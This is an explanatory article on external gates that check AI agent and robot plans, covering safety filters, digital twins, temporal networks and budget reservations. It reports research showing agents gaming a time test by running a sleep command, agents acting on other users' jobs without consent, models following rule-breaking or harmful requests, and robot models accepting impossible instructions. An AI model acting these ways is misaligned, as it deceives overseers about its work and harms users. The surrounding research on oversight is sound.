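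Agarwal's filter still reduced collisions. It surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and is designed to keep them away from an object the arm should not touch. In simulations, many of them with a moving object, the share of runs with a collision fell from 65.62% to 27.27%, and the share that completed the task without one rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. A real arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The filter's calculations took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of cases, and the arm needed a new command every 50 milliseconds.

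The remaining collisions are consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which assumes a stationary object whose position and shape are known exactly. In the tests, the filter estimated both from camera images and updated the position only every fifth step. The ellipsoids also didn't cover the elbow or upper arm.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a filter's corrections can also move a robot into situations unlike those in its training demonstrations, and the model may propose worse actions there. The paper suggests training on more varied demonstrations to address this.

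### A digital twin for a power grid

In a power grid, one command can change the flow on many lines. If two identical lines share 120 MW and an agent disconnects one, the other has to carry all 120 MW and may overload. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built a gate that uses a digital twin to predict such effects before it releases a command.

The test grid is a standard textbook case with 14 *buses* (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), five generators and 20 lines. An agent can change a generator's output, open a line, cut some customers' supply or do nothing. The twin uses *DC power flow*, a simplified set of equations in which the power on a line depends on the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends:

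power on a line = susceptance × (angle at one end − angle at the other)

The susceptance measures how easily power flows along the line. For the whole grid, the equations are

p = AᵀBAθ and f = BAθ

where θ lists the angles, A records which buses each line connects, B holds the susceptances, p is the net power entering the grid at each bus, and f is the power on each line. The gate knows p from the generation and demand. It solves the first equation for θ and puts the answer into the second to get the flows.

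Let x be the current state, a the proposed action, and S the set of states in which the grid is connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and the supply cuts stay within their allowance. The release rule is

release a only if a passes the format check and the predicted state after a is in S

If a proposed action fails the check, the gate leaves the grid unchanged, lists the limits that the action would break, and passes the case to a person or a separately certified controller. Leaving the grid unchanged is suitable when it is currently within its limits, but would not fix an existing overload.

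Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside S under three assumptions:

1. Every command goes through the gate.
2. The equipment carries out only the commands that the gate releases.
3. The twin predicts every quantity in S exactly.

Software and access controls can secure the first two. The third is never quite true of a real grid, so the study's most useful results are the ones Rafy got by relaxing it.

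The first experiment used an exact twin and drew its proposed commands from a random source instead of a language model. Rafy set the source to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time, so the experiment does not measure how often a real model would propose one. In 500 trials the source produced 421 unsafe commands. A format check let all 421 through because each had valid names and numbers. The twin blocked all of them without blocking any safe commands.

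Rafy used the same equations and data as the physical check to decide which commands were unsafe, so the perfect score shows only that the code follows its own rule. Even an independent test of 500 trials could not rule out a small failure rate. The comparison with the format check is still valid, and so is the timing result, which was less than half a millisecond per check in 95% of cases on this small grid.

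In the second experiment, Rafy gave the twin wrong data and counted the unsafe actions it accepted:

| Size of the error | Unsafe actions accepted, wrong loads | Unsafe actions accepted, ratings too high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The load errors were random at each bus, up to the stated size in either direction, so they partly cancelled out. The rating errors all went the same way. With a 20% error, every line could carry only 80% of what the twin assumed, so the twin accepted an action that put 90 MW on a line it rated at 100 MW, and the line, which could carry only 80 MW, was overloaded. An error shared by every line, such as using cool-weather ratings on a hot day, is more dangerous than random measurement noise of the same size.

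The twin had no margin in these trials. If it had lowered every rating by 20%, it would have been using the true ratings in the last cell and caught all the unsafe actions there. The same margin would have made it block safe actions whenever the original ratings were right. Rafy treats the choice of whether to use a margin as operating policy.

### What a simple twin leaves out

DC power flow ignores voltage, so a plan can satisfy every limit in TwinGridShield and still leave customers with voltages that are too low. The fuller AC equations include voltage but take longer to solve. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) used the AC equations to check plans from a language model.

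Chehade and Zhu fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, for a task from wildfire prevention. A utility switches off some power lines in dangerous weather, and the model then chooses up to three more to open so that fewer customers lose power. The training examples were solutions that an optimiser had found with the DC equations. A program checked that each of the model's answers followed the required format, named only available lines and opened no more than three.

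On a grid with 118 buses, the AC solver failed to find a solution for half of the original model's plans, a sign that the grid may have no workable operating state after the switching. Fine-tuning cut the failure rate to below 10%. A second round of training, on pairs of plans ranked by voltage, brought voltages closer to normal in the cases the solver could solve.

A much simpler neural network with one hidden layer, trained on the same solutions, had the lowest failure rate. Chehade and Zhu had only 200 scenarios for training and testing combined, so small differences between the methods may not hold in a larger test. Training did clearly make infeasible plans rarer, but even a few failures in a hundred are too many for a power grid, so each plan still needs an AC check.

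### Checking a drive on Mars

In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used a digital twin of the Perseverance rover to check two drives planned by an AI model. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can stop the rover in time if it heads for a sand trap. JPL therefore has to do most of the checking before it sends the commands.

According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers gave the company's Claude model data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude studied orbital images, built a route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its work. It wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

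The engineers then ran the commands through their digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions. They also compared the route with ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen. These showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. Perseverance drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December, as NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports.

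Two successful drives show that the procedure works in practice, but give little idea of how often a plan would fail. Neither organisation's account mentions a fault that the twin caught. The one correction Anthropic describes came from better evidence about the ground, which a more detailed simulation of the rover could not have supplied. The rover's own navigation system also steers around obstacles between the planned points, so it catches some errors that the checks on Earth miss.

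### Do robot models notice impossible instructions?

An outside check would matter less if models reliably refused physically impossible tasks. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Some were ambiguous, some referred to missing objects, and some were physically impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Each model received a photograph and an instruction and described what it would do. A refusal or a request for clarification counted as correct.

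The six main models declined between 9.2% and 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for planning robot actions, declined 16.5%. All six went ahead with most of the 50 physically impossible instructions. GPT-5.4 declined the fewest, 1 (2%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined the most, 13 (26%). The ranking of the models is uncertain because there were so few of these instructions.

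More reasoning did not solve the problem. GPT-5.4 Mini declined 14.2% of all instructions with reasoning off and 9.8% at the highest setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may help a model invent a workaround. GPT-5.4 Mini's score on the 50 impossible instructions rose from 0 to 4, which is too small a change to support a conclusion either way.

A different prompt had a much larger effect. When the prompt said that the model could decline, and included some examples, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 declined 93.6% of a sample of 1,000 tasks, up from 18.2%. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 88.6%. The low original scores therefore partly reflect a prompt that told the model to attempt the task. But declining was the correct response to every task in the benchmark, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The result doesn't show whether the new prompt also made the models refuse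 tasks they could have done.

The labels are also imperfect, because a language model described the objects in each photograph and a program marked a placement as impossible if the object's size class was larger than the container's. The models tested date from 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The size comparison is the more useful part of the study for a gate, because once the gate has reliable measurements, a line of code can rule out putting the keyboard in the cup.

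### The drone's load, wind and flight time

The blood bank's gate starts with two comparisons, using the least favourable value in each case:

| Quantity | Worst case | Limit | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 1.8 kg | 2.0 kg | 0.2 kg |
| Wind | 8 m/s | 12 m/s | 4 m/s |

Both checks pass. The weight should come from a scale at the blood bank, not from the dispatcher. If the scale could read up to 0.1 kg low, the true load might be 1.9 kg, which is still within the limit. If the wind forecast includes gusts, it could be too low by up to 4 m/s before the flight broke the limit. If it gives only the average wind, the gate needs a separate figure for the strongest gust.

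Next, the gate predicts how long the flight to the clinic will take. D3 flies at 25 m/s through the air, and a headwind reduces its speed over the ground by the speed of the wind. The distance is 24 km, or 24,000 m:

At a headwind of 5 m/s: 24,000 / (25 − 5) = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes

At a headwind of 8 m/s: 24,000 / (25 − 8) ≈ 1,412 seconds, or about 23.5 minutes

The drone can make the trip within its load and wind limits in either wind. The gate should keep both flight times instead of averaging them, because the slower flight uses more of the battery and the 3.5-minute difference could determine whether the blood reaches the clinic by 14:30.

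## Checking deadlines and durations

A flight of 20 to 23.5 minutes gets the blood to the clinic by 14:30 only if it starts early enough, which depends on the loading time, the pre-flight check and the take-off slot. For one drone, the gate could add these times up, but in larger plans some steps happen at the same time, and a delay in one can violate a time limit several steps later.

A *simple temporal network* puts all such limits into one form. Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, the founding paper on the method, treat every event as a point in time and every limit as a bound on the difference between two points:

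a ≤ Xⱼ − Xᵢ ≤ b

Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the times of two events, and a and b are the least and the most time that may pass between them. A clock time such as 14:30 also becomes a difference, measured from a starting event. For the drone, the start S is 14:00, L is the end of loading, C the end of the pre-flight check, T the take-off and A the arrival:

| Limit | Difference | Minutes | What sets the exact value |
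|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | L − S | 4 to 9 | The loading crew's speed |
| Pre-flight check | C − L | 3 | Fixed |
| Wait before take-off | T − C | 0 or more | The dispatcher |
| Take-off slot | T − S | 5 to 10 | The dispatcher, once D3 is ready |
| Flight | A − T | 20 to 23.5 | The wind |
| Deadline | A − S | At most 30 | Everything above |

### Proving that no schedule exists

Every bound can be written as "one time minus another is at most some number". A minimum fits this form with the signs reversed, so "loading takes at least 4 minutes" becomes S − L ≤ −4. Suppose the crew is slow and loading takes the full 9 minutes. Four of the limits are then

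T − S ≤ 10 (the slot closes at 14:10)

C − T ≤ 0 (take-off comes after the check)

L − C ≤ −3 (the check takes 3 minutes)

S − L ≤ −9 (loading takes 9 minutes)

Each event appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the times cancel and adding the four lines gives 0 ≤ −2. The plan is therefore two minutes short, and no schedule can meet all four limits.

A program can find such conflicts automatically by treating each inequality Xⱼ − Xᵢ ≤ w as an arrow of length w from event i to event j. The four inequalities above form a loop with a total length of −2. A loop with a negative total length is called a *negative cycle*, and a schedule exists if and only if the network has none. Dechter and colleagues credit this result to Shostak, to Liao and Wong, and to Leiserson and Saxe. If there is no negative cycle, setting each event's time to the length of the shortest path from S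 to that event gives a valid schedule.

The Floyd–Warshall algorithm computes the shortest path between every pair of events:

1. Set the distance dᵢⱼ to the length of the arrow from i to j, or to infinity if there is no arrow. Set every dᵢᵢ to 0.
2. For each event k in turn, go through every pair i and j and replace dᵢⱼ with min(dᵢⱼ, dᵢₖ + dₖⱼ).
3. If any dᵢᵢ is now negative, the network has a negative cycle, so reject the plan.
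4. Otherwise, the earliest possible time for event i is −dᵢₛ and the latest is dₛᵢ, where s is the start.

With n events this takes n³ updates, or 125 for the drone's five events, which is a negligible amount of work.

With the full ranges from the table, the drone's network has no negative cycle, so the plan is *consistent*. The algorithm returns a take-off between 14:07 and 14:10 and an arrival between 14:27 and 14:30. But loading must end by 14:07, so the plan works only if loading takes at most 7 minutes, and the crew may need 9.

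Some plans contain alternatives, such as two possible take-off slots. In an example from Dechter and colleagues, John commutes by car or bus and Fred by car or carpool. Given when John left, when Fred arrived, and how long after Fred's departure John got to work, three of the four combinations are possible, but the bus with the carpool produces a negative cycle. A gate can test each combination as a separate network, but the number of combinations multiplies with every choice, and no known method is fast for all large plans with alternatives.

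### Durations that nobody controls

A consistency check treats the loading time and the wind as if the dispatcher could choose them, so a plan passes if it works for at least one combination of values within their ranges, even though the actual values may differ.

*Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited*, a paper on planning under uncertainty, separates the durations that an agent chooses from those that "Nature" sets within known bounds. It uses three definitions of a plan that can cope with the uncontrolled durations, building on work by Vidal and Fargier from 1999:

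| Property | Definition | A version of the drone's plan that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong controllability | One fixed timetable works for all possible durations | The slot stays open until 14:15, there is no deadline, and D3 takes off at 14:12 |
| Dynamic controllability | The agent can always choose the next time using only durations that are already over | D3 must take off within a minute of finishing its check, so it leaves as soon as the check ends |
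| Weak controllability | Every combination of durations has a schedule, but the agent may need to know the durations in advance | The dispatcher must call the clinic 9 to 10 minutes before landing |

No fixed take-off time works for the plan in the second row, because the check can end at any time from 14:07 to 14:12. The plan in the last row is not dynamically controllable. Flight times vary by 3.5 minutes, and in this model the dispatcher learns the exact flight time only when the drone lands, which is too late to make the call.

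A gate should usually require dynamic controllability. Strongly controllable plans are simpler to carry out, but requiring strong controllability would block many plans that work well if the agent responds to events.

A quick test is to set every uncontrolled duration to its maximum and look for a negative cycle. If there is one, no schedule works for those durations, so nobody can guarantee the plan. Passing this test does not prove the plan is safe, because it can also fail when a duration is short. If the clinic could accept a landing only between 14:35 and 14:36, a drone that took off in time for the slowest flight would arrive too early if there were less wind.

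The full test repeatedly derives new limits from the uncontrolled durations. Some of these limits are *waits*, such as "do not start this step until the drone has landed or 22 minutes have passed since take-off". With N events and K uncontrolled durations, the algorithm needs at most N² + NK + K rounds. The drone example has five events and two uncontrolled durations, so it needs at most 37 rounds.

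The test treats the uncontrolled durations as independent, so it covers slow loading together with a strong headwind. Like the worst-case check on physical limits, it doesn't protect against values outside the stated ranges, such as a loading time of 11 minutes.

### The drone's schedule

The dispatcher's plan gives these results when D3 leaves as soon as it is ready:

| Loading | Headwind | Ready for take-off | Arrival | 14:10 slot | 14:30 deadline |
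|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min | 5 m/s | 14:07 | 14:27 | Met | Met |
| 4 min | 8 m/s | 14:07 | about 14:30:30 | Met | Missed |
| 6 min | 5 m/s | 14:09 | 14:29 | Met | Met |
| 6 min | 8 m/s | 14:09 | about 14:32:30 | Met | Missed |
| 9 min | 5 m/s | 14:12 | 14:32 | Missed | Missed |
| 9 min | 8 m/s | 14:12 | about 14:35:30 | Missed | Missed |

The arrival times in the last two rows assume that D3 could still take off after its slot had closed. The plan is consistent, but some combinations have no schedule, so it is not even weakly controllable and the gate cannot guarantee it.

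Even if the crew hurried, D3 might not arrive by 14:30. In the strongest forecast wind, it would have to take off by about 14:06:30, which leaves 3.5 minutes for loading, and loading takes at least 4. Guaranteeing an on-time arrival would require different limits, such as a slot that stays open until 14:12 and a deadline of 14:36.

As the plan proceeds, the gate can better predict whether D3 will meet the deadline. If loading takes its usual 6 minutes, the gate can calculate at 14:06 that D3 will be able to leave at 14:09. D3 then has 21 minutes for the flight, which is enough if the headwind is below about 6 m/s.

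### Rules about the order of steps

In office work, the sequence of steps can matter more than their timing. A shop's customer service agent may have to verify a customer's identity before it opens an order or issues a refund. A temporal network can express this sequence as "refund time − verification time ≥ 0", but it can't check whether the verified customer owns the order.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C that checks both. One of its rules requires that before the agent opens an order, it has looked up the customer's identity, the look-up succeeded, and the result matches the order's owner. Each time the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C does the following:

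1. It adds the proposed call to a record of the session, which holds the earlier calls, their results and the relevant data.
2. It translates the record and the rules into logical formulas and passes them to an *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together.
3. It runs the call only if the solver finds that the session could still continue in a way that keeps every rule. Otherwise it discards the call and the model tries again, up to a set limit.

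Step 3 allows for rules about the future. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, opening a file is allowed because the agent can still close it later. Agent-C cannot make the agent close the file, but if the agent stops with the file still open, the session ends with an error status.

Another rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one test, a simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, tried to issue the refund even though its instructions included the rule. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

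Kamath and colleagues tested the system on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks with cooperative customers. A task counted as completed only if the agent also kept the rules:

| Model and tasks | Kept the rules, no gate | Completed, no gate | Completed, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
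| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, both models obeyed the rules in every run. As with Soteria, this follows from the design. The completion rates show that the gate still let useful work through. In 17 retail scenarios with a malicious customer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of runs without the gate and in none with it.

The guarantee holds only if nothing else changes the data while Agent-C is checking a call. It also covers only the order of the calls, so an identity check satisfies the rule whether it happened two minutes or two hours ago. If the age of the check matters, the gate also needs an upper bound on it, such as "refund time − verification time ≤ 15 minutes".

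### How well AI agents judge time

A gate also needs an estimate of how long the AI system itself will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) measured this in *AgentTime* on 222 tasks, including coding, web research and office work. They asked each agent to work on every task for three different durations, from about a minute to 60 hours. In a separate experiment, they had each agent forecast how long a task would take and compared the forecast with the length of a run that had no time limit.

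| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error in run time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 times | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 times | 83% | 3.8 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 times | 63% | 2.6 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how much time was requested. When the requested time was 16 times longer, it worked 1.9 times longer, while Astra worked 12.1 times longer. Both agents were asked to work for a full period rather than meet a deadline, so finishing early was a failure in this test, though it would often be welcome in practice. Agents that finished on time had not always worked the whole time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command.

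Filling a requested duration and predicting one are different skills. Astra was the best of the three at filling a given time, but its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of almost three. A forecast that is too high can cause a gate to make a false block, and one that is too low can cause a false accept. Dividing all forecasts by a constant would not solve this, because about a third of Astra's and Fable's forecasts were not too high, and the correction would make the low ones worse.

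In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), GPT-5's median estimate on 68 short tasks was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The models' estimates seemed to depend on how difficult a task sounded. On 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder was quicker, GPT-5 picked the longer task only twice.

These errors may arise because a model has no direct access to the passing of time, and its speed depends on hardware it has no information about. In Garikaparthi's example, the same 200 tokens of code could take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a consumer one. A model could learn typical durations from training, but they would go out of date whenever its operator moved it to different hardware.

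Agents also have trouble timing changes in their surroundings. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) included 15 simulated smart-home tasks with timing requirements, such as bringing a room's conditions into a target range by a deadline. Anthropic's Opus 5 met all the timing requirements on 10 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 8 each. With so few tasks, the difference between the models means little. In the failed tasks, the agents often scheduled an action, but the device or room was not in the required state when the time came. A gate therefore has to predict when an action's effect will be complete, as well as check that its start time is valid.

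### Taking clocks and durations from outside the model

Giving an agent a clock helps a great deal with some tasks. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken, a tool that reported the elapsed time made the answers almost exact. When they removed timestamps and other clues from the record of the run, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.38.

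An agent may use its time badly even when it is told how much remains. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.1 had to negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. The pairs reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they knew only the total time, and in 32% when each message also came with the time remaining. Even then, most pairs ran out of time or left without a deal. When the limit was on the number of turns instead of the time, they reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations, so they were clearly able to negotiate.

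The gate should therefore keep the time itself, tell the agent how much time is left, and enforce the deadline. Its timer needs to run outside the agent's working environment, as the timer in AgentTime did, so that the agent can look up the time but cannot alter the recorded duration.

Durations should be estimated from records of the work, such as a log of past loadings at the blood bank, and from forecasts of conditions such as wind. The gate needs the range as well as the usual value. With only the usual loading time of 6 minutes, it would predict a take-off at 14:09 and fail to flag that D3 might miss its slot. The range also needs some margin, because some future loading will probably be slower than any in a short log.

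Checking the temporal network adds almost no time, but other checks can be slow. With an open model of 32 billion parameters, an average task took 333 seconds without any gate and 480 seconds with Agent-C. The extra two and a half minutes would hardly matter for a refund, but would use up most of the three minutes between D3's earliest possible take-off and the end of its slot.

The schedule should therefore include the gate's decision as an event, with a minimum and a maximum duration. If the drone's checks took one minute and loading had to wait for them, D3 would be ready between 14:08 and 14:13 instead of 14:07 and 14:12. The blood bank can avoid this delay by loading the drone during the checks, since the crew can unload it if the gate rejects the flight. The wait for a manager's answer also goes into the network as a duration that the dispatcher does not control.

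## Checking energy, money and shared capacity

A plan can meet every deadline and still fail because the battery runs out or another aircraft is on the landing pad. These two problems need different tests. Fuel, money and stock are *consumable*, so whatever one action uses is gone for the next. Runways, machines and nurses are *reusable*, because a job occupies them only for a while.

For a consumable resource, the gate keeps a running balance:

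balance at time t = starting amount − total used by t + total added by t

The balance must never fall below the reserve, so it has to be checked after each transaction, not only at the end. An account that starts with $300, pays out $400 at 9:00 and receives $500 at noon ends the day with $400, but the 9:00 payment overdraws it.

For a reusable resource, the gate adds up the simultaneous uses. Scheduling researchers call this test the *cumulative constraint*, which *Solving the Resource Constrained Project Scheduling Problem with Generalized Precedences* (2010) traces to a 1993 paper by Aggoun and Beldiceanu. Suppose task i starts at time sᵢ, lasts dᵢ and occupies rᵢ units of a resource with capacity C. In the definition given by *On inferring cumulative constraints* (2026), at every time t,

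sum of rᵢ over all tasks with sᵢ ≤ t < sᵢ + dᵢ must be at most C

Suppose a ward has two nurses, one busy from 9:00 to 9:40 and the other from 9:10 to 9:30. A proposed ten-minute job fails the check if it starts at 9:25, because the ward would need three nurses until 9:30, but it passes if it starts at 9:30. The number of nurses needed rises only when a task starts, so the gate can check only the start times. This makes a fixed timetable quick to check, but if the start times are flexible, no known method always finds a workable timetable quickly.

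Many actions need both tests. D3's flight drains its battery and occupies the drone until it returns. *Implementing Cumulative Functions with Generalized Cumulative Constraints* (2025) describes a scheduling problem with both kinds of resource, in which each task takes all its supplies from stock when it starts and adds its output when it ends. This rule is also cautious for a gate, because it excludes supplies that have not arrived.

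### The drone's battery

At 90% charge, D3's 1,000 Wh battery has 700 Wh usable after the 200 Wh reserve. The drone draws 1.2 kW on the way out with the blood and 1.0 kW on the way back without it, and the take-offs and landings use 60 Wh in total. Energy is power multiplied by time, so the gate can reuse the flight times it has already calculated:

| Part of the trip | Wind of 5 m/s | Wind of 8 m/s |
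|---|---|---|
| Outbound | 20 min, 400 Wh | 23.5 min, 471 Wh |
| Return | 13.3 min, 222 Wh | 12.1 min, 202 Wh |
| Take-offs and landings | 60 Wh | 60 Wh |
| Total | 682 Wh | 733 Wh |
| Compared with 700 Wh usable | 18 Wh left | 33 Wh short |

The tailwind on the return does not make up for the headwind. Compared with calm air, an 8 m/s wind adds 151 Wh to the energy used outbound and saves only 65 Wh on the way back.

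The trip stays within the limit in winds of up to about 6.25 m/s. The forecast goes up to 8 m/s, so the proposal fails the worst-case check. Charging the battery to 94% would make 740 Wh usable, which is enough for any wind in the forecast.

### Two proposals that pass separately and fail together

Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget with $500 left. Agent A proposes buying a part for $400, and agent B proposes buying one for $300. Both proposals reach the gate before either agent has paid. The gate compares each price with the $500 balance without counting the other purchase, so it allows both, and the account ends up $200 overdrawn.

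Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this fault with three agents that called Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. They shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each call cost 23 units. Every agent checked the budget before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. In all 30 trials, the agents exceeded the budget by spending a total of 69 units. When each agent had to reserve its share first, none of the 30 trials went over budget. The settings made the trials almost identical, so the result shows how the fault occurs but not how often it happens in practice.

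### Hold, confirm, release, expire

A *reservation* sets money aside before the action starts. The gate then tests each new proposal against

available = budget − spent − held

| Event | Available | Held | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| The gate holds $400 for agent A | $100 | $400 | $0 |
| Agent B requests $300, and the gate refuses | $100 | $400 | $0 |
| A's order costs $380, so the gate confirms $380 and releases $20 | $120 | $0 | $380 |

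The gate has to check the balance and place the hold in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise two holds could both pass, just as the two purchases did. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, separates this kind of reservation from a "preflight" check, which can reject an oversized request but doesn't reserve anything.

If agent A crashed before ordering, its hold would lock up $400 forever, so holds need an expiry time. But Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that expiry can also cause overspending. Suppose A sends its order and the reply gets lost. The hold expires, the gate returns the $400 to the budget, and B spends $300 of it before A's order goes through.

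The gate should therefore release an expired hold only after verifying that the order was never sent or did not take effect. Otherwise, the money should stay on hold until the seller's system confirms what happened. Each order also needs a unique number so that the seller can recognise a repeated message and avoid charging twice. Zhu and Wang tested their version of these rules with simulated crashes and repeated messages, but not in a live payment system.

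A hold should cover the highest possible cost, but this can block actions that the budget could cover. In Khan's test, three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and the gate held 31 units for a call that cost 23. Only one agent could proceed, although the budget would have covered two. Dividing the budget equally in advance blocked all three, because each agent's 20-unit share was too small for a 31-unit hold. With 100 units to divide, all three could run.

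Dividing a budget among agents means they don't need to check a shared balance before each purchase. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) requires the shares an agent gives its helpers to total no more than its own budget. A spending ceiling written into a delegation token does not enforce this, since two helpers with the same $500 ceiling could spend $1,000 between them.

Reservations for reusable resources cover a period of time. If D3 takes off within its slot, it could reach the clinic between 14:27 and about 14:33:30. A hold on the landing pad has to cover that whole period plus unloading time.

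### How well agents predict what they will need

Nobody knows in advance what open-ended work, such as fixing a software bug, will cost, so the agent's own estimate is an obvious thing to use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repairs and simulated warehouse management. They recorded each model working without a budget limit, then replayed the recording to the same model turn by turn. At each turn, the model either gave a range for the remaining cost or declared the task impossible.

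Even in the best of the 20 combinations of model and task, the estimated range contained the true cost only half the time. In all 20, estimates that missed were more often too low than too high. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found the opposite for running times, so designers of a gate cannot assume that all resource estimates err in the same direction.

The warnings also came late. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Stopping at the first "impossible" would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens (the chunks of text by which providers bill for model use) spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That is a good tradeoff when the budget is tokens, but a late warning is much less useful for a drone, which needs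 enough energy left to return.

A gate can make its own projection of total use by multiplying the average use per step so far by the total number of steps. For money spent in the warehouse tasks, this was often about as accurate as the models' estimates. The method only works when the number of steps is known in advance, as it was in the warehouse tasks, which always had 12 turns.

Telling an agent how much of its budget remains can help it use it better. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested web research agents with separate limits on searches and page visits. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising both limits from 10 to 100 increased accuracy on a set of hard questions only from 10.3% to 12.6%. The agent used about 14 searches on average and left most of its budget unused.

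The researchers then added a note after each tool result, listing the calls used and remaining. With the note and limits of 10 calls, accuracy was 12.8%, about the same as with limits of 100 and no note, and the cost per question was 31% lower. Their full system, BATS, also adjusts its planning and answer checking to the remaining budget, and it reached 24.6% with limits of 100. Some of that gain came from using more of the budget, since accuracy was 18.7% when BATS stopped at its first verified answer. In all these tests, the surrounding program enforced the limits by ending the run when a budget ran out.

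### When each user has their own agent

Reservations stop a group of agents from overspending, but the group can still waste what it has. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages, across 77 scenarios in four settings. In one scenario, researchers wanted jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but they shared a consumable budget of 100 million tokens and a reusable capacity of 400,000 tokens a minute.

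| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code changes before a deadline: value merged, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Full clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

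In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

In the token setting, larger teams spent more on jobs they never finished, and many agents did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a measure of total output would not reveal the problem. An AI judge decided what counted as consent, and the researchers did not compare its decisions with human ones.

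Among the personal assistants, the main problem appeared to be timing. The user's request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but in about a third to a half of runs that agent ordered before the message reached its context. Paliskara and colleagues added a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. When they repeated failed runs, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% with the check and 46% without it, and Sonnet 5 did so in 62% and 30%. A gate for shared resources can likewise block an action until the agent has read its messages.

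A clear order of priority helped too. In the code setting, the teams reached 97% of the best possible value when every agent knew the priorities and a lead agent dropped the least important change. But someone has to set those priorities, and users with competing goals may not agree on them.

Agents that have the same model and information can also leave capacity idle by all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine GPT-5.6 Sol agents completed an average of 6.0 of eight possible jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number but fell to 5.1 when all nine received the same number, so the benefit came from the differences between agents.

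### Where resource checks fail

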